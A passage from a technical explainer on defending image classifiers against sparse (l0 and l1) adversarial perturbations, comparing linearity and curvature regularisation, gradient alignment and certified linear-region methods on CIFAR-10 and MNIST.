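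The highest of these 2025 results for l0, 61.7% with a budget of 20 pixels, comes from a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the trade-off loss and 20-step attacks. For l1, Croce and Hein reported 60.3% with a budget of 12 in 2021, which may no longer be the best result. The l0 and l1 figures are not directly comparable, because changing 20 colour pixels can produce a total l1 change of up to 60, far above 12, whereas an l1 attack can spread its change over the whole image.

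### Training for linearity

If nonlinearity lets a network defeat a cheap attack without becoming robust, one response is to penalise nonlinearity directly. Local linearity regularisation, from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), rests on a simple inequality. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, and let γ be the largest error of the linear prediction within the allowed set. Then

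loss at x + δ ≤ loss at x + |g · δ| + γ

The goal of training is to keep all three terms small. Reducing γ alone would not be enough, because a steep linear function is easy to attack. The inequality is not a guarantee in practice, because a search for the largest error may miss it and return a γ that is too small.

Curvature regularisation, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares gradients instead. It penalises

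‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖²

where z is a chosen direction of length 1 and h is a small distance. The penalty is zero if the gradient does not change along that direction. Computing it takes only one extra gradient, but it constrains curvature only along z.

Both methods were designed mainly for dense changes. A network that is nearly linear within an l-infinity budget of 8/255 may not stay so when a single coordinate crosses its whole range, a change about 32 times as large. Curvature regularisation has the same limitation if h is small.

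Gradient alignment, a related method, is a more direct test. It penalises a network when its gradients at the clean and perturbed images point in different directions. In the l1 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, adding it to one-step training made almost no difference (36.4% compared with 36.3% on CIFAR-10). Under l0, Zhong and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0.0%. These results show that the existing penalty does not transfer well, though they do not rule out a version that enforces linearity along large sparse changes.

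### Enlarging the linear regions

ReLU networks allow a stricter approach because they are exactly linear within each region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* adds a penalty during training when an image is too close to the edge of its linear region or to the decision boundary. If both are at least a distance r away, no perturbation shorter than r can change the predicted class.

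Croce and Hein extended the idea in 2020 to cover l1 and l-infinity changes together. Suppose the network is linear, and its prediction correct, throughout an l1 ball and an l-infinity ball around the image. Both balls then lie in the part of the linear region on the correct side of every decision boundary. This part is convex, so it also contains every line segment joining a point in one ball to a point in the other.

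This also gives a guarantee for l2. If the l1 and l∞ balls have radii ε₁ and ε∞, and ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, their convex hull (the two balls and the points between them) contains an l2 ball of radius √(ε₁ε∞). For ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, that radius is about 0.32. On an MNIST image, the two balls alone would guarantee an l2 radius of only about 0.105.

Of these defences, this is the only one designed to guarantee robustness to l1 changes, and the guarantee carries over to l0. A change to k coordinates has an l1 size of at most k, so an l1 radius just above 1 covers any change to a single coordinate. Covering 20 full colour pixels would require a radius of 60. A stronger attack cannot overturn a valid guarantee, but it can lower the accuracy measured beyond the guaranteed radius. The defence is hard to scale because large networks have region edges very close to almost every image.

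### Does a flatter boundary help the defender or the attacker?

Flattening a decision boundary can by itself help the attacker. In the earlier 100-coordinate example, an attack had to change at least five coordinates because the boundary was curved. If the boundary were flat, with the same margin and gradient, changing one coordinate would be enough. Most measured boundaries near natural images bend away from the images, so flattening these boundaries without increasing the margin or reducing the largest weights could make sparse attacks easier.

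In practice, adversarial training also moves the boundary further away, so it can still make the network more robust. SparseFool ran faster on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but it had to change more pixels.

Flatness also helps the defender measure robustness. If the network is linear over the whole range of allowed changes, the sorting rule from the flat case gives the smallest l0 change exactly, which proves that no sparser change works. Strong curvature makes this calculation unreliable. It can also make an attack that uses little compute fail, as in catastrophic overfitting, even though a better attack can still find perturbations that work.
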